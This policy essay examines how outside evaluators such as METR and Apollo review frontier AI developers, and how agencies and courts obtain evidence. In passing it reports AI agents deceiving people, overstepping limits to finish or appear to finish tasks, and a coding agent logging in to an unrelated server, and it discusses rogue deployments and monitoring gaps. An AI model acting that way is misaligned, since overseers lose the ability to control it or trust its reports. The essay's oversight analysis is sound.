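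The two sides could also agree on the evidence but disagree about whether the threshold was crossed, because "twice as fast" has more than one meaning. METR's overall estimate compares the current pace of progress with an earlier pace. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes Anthropic's claim as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI. If the pace in October was twice the earlier one and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the earlier one, so AI would have made progress only about 1.7 times as fast. If the pace was three times the earlier one, with the same share due to AI, AI would have made progress about 2.1 times as fast. These figures describe October rather than July. They also measure the progress of the models, which may speed up less than research does because it also depends on computing power. A reviewer's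 conclusion about the threshold can therefore depend on which comparison the company's policy intends.

In a comment that thezvi quotes, Cotra wrote that, on her reading of the Anthropic assessment and the company's policy, Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In its official review, METR said only that this was plausible, and only for the models of mid-July. Cotra investigated the Hugging Face attack, but she describes the Anthropic assessment as her colleagues' work.

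McCandlish's reply did not settle the matter. He wrote that he shared many of METR's conclusions, and that AI was speeding up research but it was hard to say by how much. For Anthropic's position on its own policy, he referred to a report the company planned to publish in the following weeks, with its analysis of the speed of progress and new safety and security measures. He also distinguished METR's assessment from the standing programme of embedded evaluators that Anthropic had promised in September.

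### What changed between May and November

In May, METR had reviewed the same subject in Anthropic's February risk report, mostly from documents. Because the reviewer and the company were the same both times, the two reviews are the closest available comparison between less and more access.

| | Review published in May 2026 | Review published in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Opus 4.6 and weaker models | Anthropic's models as of mid-July |
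| Non-public material | Survey questions, summaries of follow-up conversations, an internal review and some monitoring results | The private risk report, scores of unreleased models, data on computing power and research efficiency, and about 15 interviews |
| METR's view of the risk | Very low | Low |
| Main objection | The evidence did not adequately support the conclusion | The models may have crossed the early-warning threshold |

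METR could tell the public considerably more in its November review than in its May review. In May, it could mainly point out gaps in Anthropic's argument, whereas in November it could give its own estimate of the quantity in question and name a specific statement it would have worded differently.

Other things besides access had also changed. The models had become more capable, so METR might have raised the question of the threshold even with the documents it had in May. Anthropic's evidence was different too, because the February argument depended on the staff survey, whereas the August report contained numerical estimates that a reviewer could recalculate. METR also had more time and more money, and announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It wrote about the July models at the end of October, after seeing how their successors performed, so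 it had scores that would not have been available to a reviewer who had to decide in July.

Some of METR's findings required access to confidential material but not presence inside the company. METR found the gap between "not yet by a factor of 2" and "plausible we do exceed" by reading the private risk report, and calculated the figure of 1.97 from the same document. Anthropic could have sent that report to a reviewer who never visited the company, much as it had shared unpublished text for the earlier reviews. It could also have sent the unreleased models' scores as a file, although it might have been less willing to let data that sensitive leave its control.

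The interviews and the frequent meetings with the two Anthropic researchers are harder to replace. METR revised its view of the bottlenecks several times as it learned more. A reviewer who had received one set of documents and written one report might have published the first of those views. The Hugging Face investigators misread a name until their third visit. In both cases, the reviewers benefited from being able to return with new questions once they had begun to understand the evidence.

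## The terms on which outside evaluators see, ask and publish

METR could ask follow-up questions at both Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies allowed it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Over the next two months, the companies turned these promises into agreements. The terms of these agreements largely determine how much context evaluators can gather and how much of it they can publish.

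### Who controls the report

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But two people quoted in a Reuters story in The Indian Express said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One source said that by 8 October Anthropic had shifted its position in talks with some evaluators.

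Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods and conclusions and what they published. It said it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms only. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. It said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

These replies still leave the companies a good deal of control. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so if the developer decides what counts as confidential, its right to remove confidential information can be almost as strong as a right to approve publication. Reuters saw one contract that required an evaluation firm to get the developer's consent before publishing any confidential information.

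The three-week exercise by METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI in July and August shows that evaluators can see much more than the public is told. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they had deep access to internal code and documents and could talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so readers, like the audience in Dye's model, did not know whether a missing result existed.

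### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators will see this material on the public's behalf and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

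CNA describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. Those in the third have similar publication rights and employee-like access. METR is the only third-tier evaluator so far.

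Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. This encouragement may matter more than the laptops, because METR will get informal information only if staff talk to it. It also means employees don't have to wonder whether an honest answer would break a rule.

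METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Without customer data, it can learn little about how customers set up and use their agents. If Anthropic's lawyers direct the internal inquiry after an incident, the inquiry's account of the causes may be privileged, and METR would have to work out the causes from logs and interviews.

The exclusion of architecture appears to serve commercial interests, but it could also limit safety review, because a model's design can affect whether people can follow its reasoning. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions a September article claiming that OpenAI's Astra model had a design that improved performance but made its reasoning steps less visible. If Anthropic adopted such a design, METR might notice that the written reasoning had become less informative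 without being able to find out why.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can dispute these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. These terms are considerably better for readers than the broad redaction rights METR had accepted for its November publications on automated research. Because those publications came out under the broader rights, they show little about how the narrower terms will work in practice.

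In the first tier, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights afterwards. A trial period is reasonable for a reviewer new to the company's systems, who could misread them. But the company could correct misreadings with only a right to comment on drafts, whereas a right of approval also lets it block an accurate report. An evaluator hoping to move to a higher tier has another reason to avoid a dispute with the company.

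### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which AI companies voluntarily accepted independent assessment in September. Depending on the task, evaluators may receive model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, access to monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with staff. This is much more than outside testers of GPT-5 received, but each evaluator gets only what it and OpenAI agree it needs.

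thezvi quotes the terms at length. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will examine four claims:

- training did not reward models for subversion, meaning covert work against their developers' intentions;
- strong tests do not bring out subversion;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that Apollo will see reinforcement learning runs (training by reward), including the rewards and any available reasoning, and can query checkpoints saved partway through training. In the case of the coding agent that logged in to a second server, this evidence could show whether its rewards had taught it to go around obstacles.

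METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed to a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not agreed on its scope. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models, will check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. A planned follow-up in early 2027 would add information about how the results affect release decisions.

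Researchers from Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. thezvi compares this to contract work, which seems fair. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders few grounds for judging a safety case.

| Evaluator and developer | Scope | Duration | Systems and records | Contact with staff | Redaction and publication |
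|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Amodei committed to an ongoing arrangement | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, without customer data, privileged material or architecture | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | Four months, six people | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and rewards, monitoring systems | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not because it is unfavourable |
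| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one training run | First phase covers that run | Checkpoints, training and test attempts, monitoring records | Not in OpenAI's list of what METR will receive | OpenAI redacts confidential information first |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, then about eight more in 2027 if plans hold | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | No public results about internal-only models |
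| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Continues as the collaboration develops | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Publishes some findings |

### What the terms do to context

Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims and specific models and periods. This narrow scope lets a small team study one question properly in four months, but it works less well when an incident has a cause nobody expected. Apollo's first claim covers the coding agent's login if rewards in training caused it. But if the cause was a working password that an engineer left in a badly sealed test environment, it falls outside all four claims, and Apollo might have no right to see the access settings.

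OpenAI also selects the employees with whom Apollo can speak, although Apollo can suggest names. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, if anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI's list can leave out important people even if it is drawn up in good faith. Suppose 200 employees work on the systems under review, five of them know about a serious flaw, and OpenAI approves 20 people at random. The chance that at least one of the five is on the list is about 41%. The odds would improve if OpenAI approved the people who know the systems best, but they could get worse if it approved those whom managers trust to present the work well.

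None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. People tend to write in chat what they would leave out of a formal document, such as that a result looks odd or that a deadline forced a shortcut. Chat may be most useful to evaluators for working out which questions to ask and who could answer them. It also contains a lot of private and commercial material, so developers have some reason to restrict access, but they could offer searches limited to particular projects.

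Apollo also needs an attestation, OpenAI's formal confirmation of a fact, before it can publish something it learned only in conversation. Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that the grader gave full marks to any build that passed, however the agent got it to pass. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI attests to it or if Apollo can confirm it independently, for example from the training records. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

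A request for attestation makes somebody check what an engineer has said, which is useful because an engineer may be wrong about another team's work, as Anthropic's staff were about the training pressure on the chain of thought. It also turns a casual remark into a statement the company is responsible for. But the request tells OpenAI what the evaluators have heard. With a short list of approved interviewees, the company could often guess who told them, and an employee who expects this may say less.

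A refusal is also hard to interpret. Suppose 20% of the facts Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to are unfavourable, and OpenAI refuses to confirm any of these but also refuses 30% of the others to protect trade secrets. A refusal then raises the chance that a fact is unfavourable from 20% to about 45%. Readers would have reason to be suspicious, but if they assumed the fact was unfavourable, they would be wrong more often than not.

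OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable, but may withhold it for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's answer

Critics argue that these terms fall well short of what Altman promised in September. Von Arx said that an employee who could talk only to approved colleagues and had no Slack would hardly count as an employee, and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to staff at all. thezvi adds that the pilots are short and that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

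That last gap matters because this kind of check is one of the more obvious tasks for an outsider. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* examines how an independent party could do it and sets out minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive options for choices such as which sources the reviewer consults and how the findings affect deployment. Apollo could find that OpenAI's models show no sign of subversion without learning whether the company had carried out every test its own policy requires.

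Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluation team. The magazine's publisher disclosed that it is suing OpenAI, but the article's main points rest on published terms. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. METR had said evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

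OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and ask for statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, described the access as deep and focused on the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under review.

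The lack of standards explains why the four agreements differ, but not why OpenAI offered less than Altman had promised. Anthropic had no agreed standard either when it gave METR broader access a month earlier. "Employee-like" is vague, since large companies restrict what most of their staff can see, but even an employee with limited access can usually ask a colleague a question without first telling management. The critics are right that OpenAI's current terms don't meet the pledge, although the pilots could still become a first step towards it.

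OpenAI deserves some credit for openness about the limits. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo saw permission to explain the terms and limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement. Readers of Apollo's reports will therefore know some of what Apollo could not examine.

### Three dismissals

A dispute over three OpenAI employees may also affect what staff tell outsiders. OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni on 1 October. The Free Press Journal, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outsiders who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's security team had asked them to unlock their personal phones and show it their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

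OpenAI first said the three researchers had handled sensitive information outside its established procedures, in a statement quoted in The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. A longer statement on 9 October, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter. OpenAI denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and repeated its commitment to embedding outside assessors.

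The researchers deny breaking any rules. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, even though talking to METR was his job. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. According to the open letter, Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI models open to monitoring, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The researchers feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to speak freely.

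OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The effect on other employees doesn't depend entirely on the answer, because they have seen the company dismiss people over contacts with outside evaluators without publicly explaining exactly what it prohibited. Suppose again that 30 employees recognise a false answer the company has given to a reviewer. If each one's chance of reporting it falls from 5% to 1%, the chance of at least one report falls from 79% to 26%.

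The new protocol could partly offset this for the employees on Apollo's list, who at least know that they may talk. Employees who aren't on the list, including any OpenAI didn't think of, are more likely to be put off, because evaluators must involve the company if one of them makes contact.

### Why developers set limits

Developers worry most about trade secrets. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. The parties discussed having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from being embedded at one developer while working at another. Both measures could reduce leaks, but observers would make frank interviews less likely, and the ban would make it harder to compare companies.

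Some information could also help attackers, and some could help competitors develop dangerous models faster, as McCandlish argued about the redactions in METR's assessment. A developer may fear that evaluators will uncover misconduct or that a court will force it to hand over the evaluators' notes. OpenAI has some reason to fear legal consequences, since California sued it the same week the company announced its pilots. The state alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 loss-of-control incidents.

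These are better reasons to limit what evaluators publish than to limit what they see. A company can't take back a published training method, but it can vet six people, give them its own laptops and control what leaves the building. Evaluators will still remember what they have read, but the company already accepts much the same risk with employees who might later join a competitor.

Evaluators reply that, to judge a risk, they often need the facts a company most wants to protect. TecnoAndroid cites an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety research group. Only the training data and evaluation logs would show whether a developer had trained a model to do well on a test for resistance to being shut down. If so, a good score would be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

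Cotra (2026) also argues, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that evidence should be published more widely even if METR had perfect access. Auditors normally check standardised claims by settled methods, but AI companies don't yet make such claims about loss of control, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. An auditor's verdict therefore depends heavily on opaque judgement. She argues that the field can't develop proper standards this way, because other researchers need to see the evidence to criticise and improve the methods.

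Cotra's argument seems right about the evidence a conclusion depends on, but it doesn't require a developer to publish its training recipes. When that evidence must stay secret, a second evaluator with the same access would at least show readers how much the verdict depends on who makes it.

Evaluators also depend on developers for access. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that they give something up for privileged access. METR has, however, assessed models from DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, and it could do the same with a public model from a developer that refused it access. It couldn't test unreleased models or internal monitoring without the developer's help.

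### Proposals for better terms

The most detailed proposal comes from GovAI, a research organisation that studies the governance of AI. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, divide the design of an assessment into seven questions. (Charnock also led the earlier paper that proposed three levels of access for outside testers.)

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
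|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Agent monitoring, agents' security controls and permissions, model alignment | All three at a minimum, with other areas later |
| How do they gather information? | Infrastructure, staff, documents | All three, on a par with employees who do similar work |
| How long does the assessment last? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| When does it take place? | When the developer chooses, periodically, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuously, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
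| What terms govern it? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protections | Agree all of these in advance |
| What do evaluators publish? | Nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody formally, a senior employee, an oversight body such as the board, or a government body | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body; later also government in the gravest cases |

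Charnock and colleagues would reverse the usual burden of justification by giving evaluators whatever they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to tell them. This would have helped the Hugging Face investigators, who could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Evaluators would also keep editorial control and state whether any redactions were material to their conclusions.

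Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes fairly close to these recommendations. OpenAI's pilots cover alignment and some monitoring, but none focuses mainly on agents' permissions. If the coding agent had reached the second server because of a forgotten password, an assessment of permissions would be the most likely to reveal this. Continuous assessment would also help because developers keep changing their models and tools after a review. But it would be expensive, and Charnock and colleagues accept periodic reviews as an interim measure.

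The proposal on escalation addresses a problem that better access would not solve. An evaluator who finds a serious problem between two quarterly reports needs to be able to tell someone with the authority to act. Under the proposal, a senior employee would be formally accountable for the response, and the developer would publish which recommendations it intended to adopt, so that readers could see whether an assessment had changed anything.

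METR set out its approach to risk assessment on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports METR's promise that its report on Anthropic will describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work. Private interviews would be the largest change from Apollo's terms if staff could speak without OpenAI knowing who said what. Timely publication matters because a finding about one model loses much of its value once the developer replaces it.

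Charnock and colleagues report that the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has also endorsed embedded assessments and set out minimum conditions for their credibility. In a public letter in September, evaluators demanded independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed it. Protection from retaliation would address Chowdhury's concern more directly than a right to publish, because an evaluator who expects to lose access after a critical report may soften it even with a right to publish it. A contract could guarantee access for a fixed period whatever the evaluator publishes, but the developer could still choose another evaluator when that period ends.

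## One reviewer for many developers: agencies, auditors and courts

A developer that dislikes an evaluator's report can choose another evaluator when the contract ends. It can't do that if the law makes one body the reviewer of every developer. Such a body can also compare companies, but it may not understand any one of them well. That depends mostly on whether it has access to training records, logs and staff, or receives only documents and finished models.

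### Four companies in one report

METR has tried a voluntary version of central review. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR assessed whether the agents these companies use internally could start a rogue deployment, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI and how fast it was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

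METR assessed companies rather than individual models, and it plans to repeat the assessment periodically instead of waiting for a model release. This approach suits risks from internal use, which can begin months before a company releases a model or come from a model it never releases.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

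Evidence from several companies helps reviewers explain this kind of behaviour. If only one developer's agents logged in to servers unrelated to their task, reviewers would first suspect a faulty grader or a badly sealed test environment there. If the same thing happened at developers with different graders and environments, a shared cause would be more likely, such as rewarding models for finished tasks. METR could look for such patterns because the companies had privately reported incidents to it, in addition to those in public system cards and its own tests.

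A METR researcher had tested agent monitoring at Anthropic from the inside, but for other companies METR relied more on what they told it. METR found that monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. It also relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Anthropic's mistaken answer about training pressure in 2025 is a reason for some caution about these statements. A company could truthfully deny any intention and still have applied such pressure by accident, which only training records would show.

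METR knew that the architectures of the companies' most capable models didn't let them carry out long chains of serial reasoning without writing them down in the chain of thought. This was a large part of why METR expected monitoring of that reasoning to work. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR now can't see model architecture, so it may find it harder to check whether this limit still holds.

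Readers of the public report learned much less than METR did about how the companies differ. METR tried not to invite salient comparisons between them. It let the companies redact or anonymise non-public information, and noted redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR says it made these choices because it needs good relationships with the companies, although it takes no payment for risk assessments.

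A better reason to be wary of rankings is that companies may catch different shares of their agents' misbehaviour. Suppose one company's agents misbehave 50 times and its monitoring catches 80% of the cases, while another's misbehave 100 times and its monitoring catches 20%. The first company would report 40 incidents and the second 20, so the second would look safer although its agents misbehaved twice as often. To correct for this, a central reviewer needs to know how thoroughly each company looked for misbehaviour, which requires access to its monitoring and the people who run it.

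Companies could also leave the pilot without public notice at any point before they approved disclosing their information. If 20% of companies in such a scheme had a serious problem, and half of those withdrew after seeing their private report, only 11% of the remaining companies would have one, and readers would not know that any had withdrawn. Nothing suggests that a company withdrew from METR's pilot, but a permanent scheme would need at least to publish the names of the companies that started.

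### Agencies that test by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models in cooperation with developers, before and after release. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that AISI had assessed 30 models by the end of 2025. AISI's account of its first year, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, lists automated tests, tests of agents, probing by experts, and trials of how much a model helps people with a task. All of these measure what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. They suit inability arguments but provide little evidence of why a model behaves as it does. AISI thought the science was too young for an outside evaluator to certify that a system was safe.

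A body with many models to test also has to ration its attention. AISI described three tiers of testing. The first consists of quick automated tests, which take one or two weeks including the report. If they produce something concerning or surprising, AISI adds manual work. The most thorough tests, which can take several weeks, follow only after a significant jump in capability or a worrying result. This is a sensible use of scarce experts, but the later tests can only find what the earlier ones have flagged. If automated tests flagged an unusual danger 30% of the time and experts then confirmed it 80% of the time, the two steps together would catch it 24% of the time. AISI acknowledged that it was still an open question how well results from one tier predict those from the next.

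The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having renegotiated earlier ones with other developers. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow tests in classified environments with experts from across government. The announcement does not mention training records or interviews with staff.

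Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that participation was voluntary and that the centre had no permanent legal standing. In August, the White House finalised another voluntary framework, for testing models' hacking capabilities, but it had not published the text as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore couldn't tell what evidence the government asks for. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the executive order on frontier AI, objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on faith in institutions rather than on verifiable evidence.

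A public agency doesn't depend on developers for its income, but it may depend on politicians. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his job as the centre's director after four days. Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post, reports that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his equity in the company to take the post. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. People who can interpret a training log have usually worked for a developer. If a government won't hire them for that reason, its agency will have trouble understanding the records it obtains.

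### Laws that require evidence

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger formal powers. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and any other information it needs to check whether the developer of a general-purpose model complies. If that isn't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the model and its source code. These developers' duties took effect on 2 August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is too early to judge how the office will use this power.

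The office could use a demand for information to get the coding agent's graders and scored training attempts, if it knew enough to ask for them. The two articles don't mention private interviews with employees. The office might therefore receive a correct written answer to its question without hearing the remark from an engineer that would have led it to ask a different one.

The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, also brings in private evaluators. Signatories with the most capable models agree to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test those models. They may skip the independent testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. The code lets evaluators receive training data and activations where appropriate, so it could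 give them more access than most voluntary testing has so far, depending largely on who decides what is appropriate.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies on disclosure. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. They must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, but it does not require an outside audit. The state therefore relies on what developers, and any employees who come forward, tell it. It can compare accounts from several developers, but it has no routine way to check a summary against the logs.

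| Reviewer | Can it compel? | Models | Training records and logs | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, for its Frontier Risk Report | No | Internal models with raw reasoning | Companies' accounts of training and monitoring; reported incidents | Exchanges with staff; one researcher inside Anthropic |
| UK AISI | No | Before and after release | Not among the methods it lists | Not among the methods it lists |
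| US centre | No | Before and after release, often with safeguards reduced | None mentioned in its announcement | None mentioned in its announcement |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes, with source code | Can demand them as information | No express right to private interviews |
| California, under SB 53 | Yes, for set reports | No | Incident reports and risk summaries | Employees who come forward |
| A court, through discovery | Yes, after argument | Possible | Possible | Sworn testimony |

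A court can obtain everything relevant to explaining a model's behaviour, but only after someone has sued, and the developer can contest each request.

### Courts and the problem of asking for evidence

Before trial in an American civil case, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other through a process called discovery. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) found a Catch-22 when that evidence is inside a proprietary system. A court may refuse access unless the party requesting it shows why it is necessary, but that party often can't show this without having seen the evidence.

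Suppose the coding agent's login damaged a customer's server, and the customer suspects that training had rewarded the agent for going around obstacles. The developer could answer that its published description of the training is enough, that its own tests show the agent is reliable, or that an engineer made the final decision. Cen and colleagues found all three kinds of argument in past cases. Developers also object that the requested material is secret, that disclosing it would violate users' privacy, or that producing it would cost too much. By the time a court rules, the developer may have replaced the model.

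Courts have disagreed about whether defendants may see the source code of TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a DNA sample came from a particular person. In a 2015 case, a California court refused access because patents and articles already explained the method. It also relied on validation studies, largely the work of the program's developer, who had a financial interest in the program. In 2021, a New Jersey court ordered disclosure in a similar case. It noted that the developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies, and recognised that using a developer's evidence as a reason to refuse an independent check of that evidence would be circular.

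The New Jersey defendant also argued from the example of FST, another program that used the same general method. In an earlier case, a federal court had ordered the release of FST's code, and an audit then found that the program left out certain weakly informative parts of the DNA. The documentation did not mention this omission, which later proved to overstate the likelihood of guilt. This is a good argument for central review, since a court learned from a fault in one system what to look for in another. It is also an argument for access to the details, because two systems that fit the same description can behave differently.

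Courts can't be relied on to issue such orders. Cen and colleagues counted 24 TrueAllele proceedings with a dispute over the source code, and courts declined to compel disclosure in 21. The count covers one program used mostly in criminal cases, so it is a weak guide to what a state with its own lawyers could obtain from an AI company. Still, judges who see one case at a time evidently don't apply a common standard.

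Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for these disputes, based on ideas such as proportionality and reasonable alternatives. Their most useful suggestion is that one kind of access can often replace another. A developer unwilling to hand over a model's internals might instead provide user logs, many queries and the computing power to analyse them. Experiments by Goyal and colleagues only partly support this, because extra queries could not make up for missing internals when the developer cheated. A judge would need a neutral expert to tell whether a substitute is good enough, and Cen and colleagues note that independent experts are becoming scarce.

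### California against OpenAI

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, may test how much a court can uncover. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that this led to the attack on Hugging Face. It bases the suit on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. No court has ruled on these claims.

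The dispute is partly about evidence. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had subpoenaed OpenAI about six weeks earlier. The complaint alleges that the company responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling. It replied that it had briefed Bonta's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026).

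If the allegation is true, six weeks of legal compulsion had produced less than the three investigators invited by OpenAI obtained in six days. The comparison is limited, because the investigators had a narrower question and had agreed to confidentiality, while anything OpenAI gives to Bonta may be used against it. But it fits the theory that an informed party says less to a receiver whose interests are further from its own, a problem that a power to compel evidence does little to solve until someone enforces that power.

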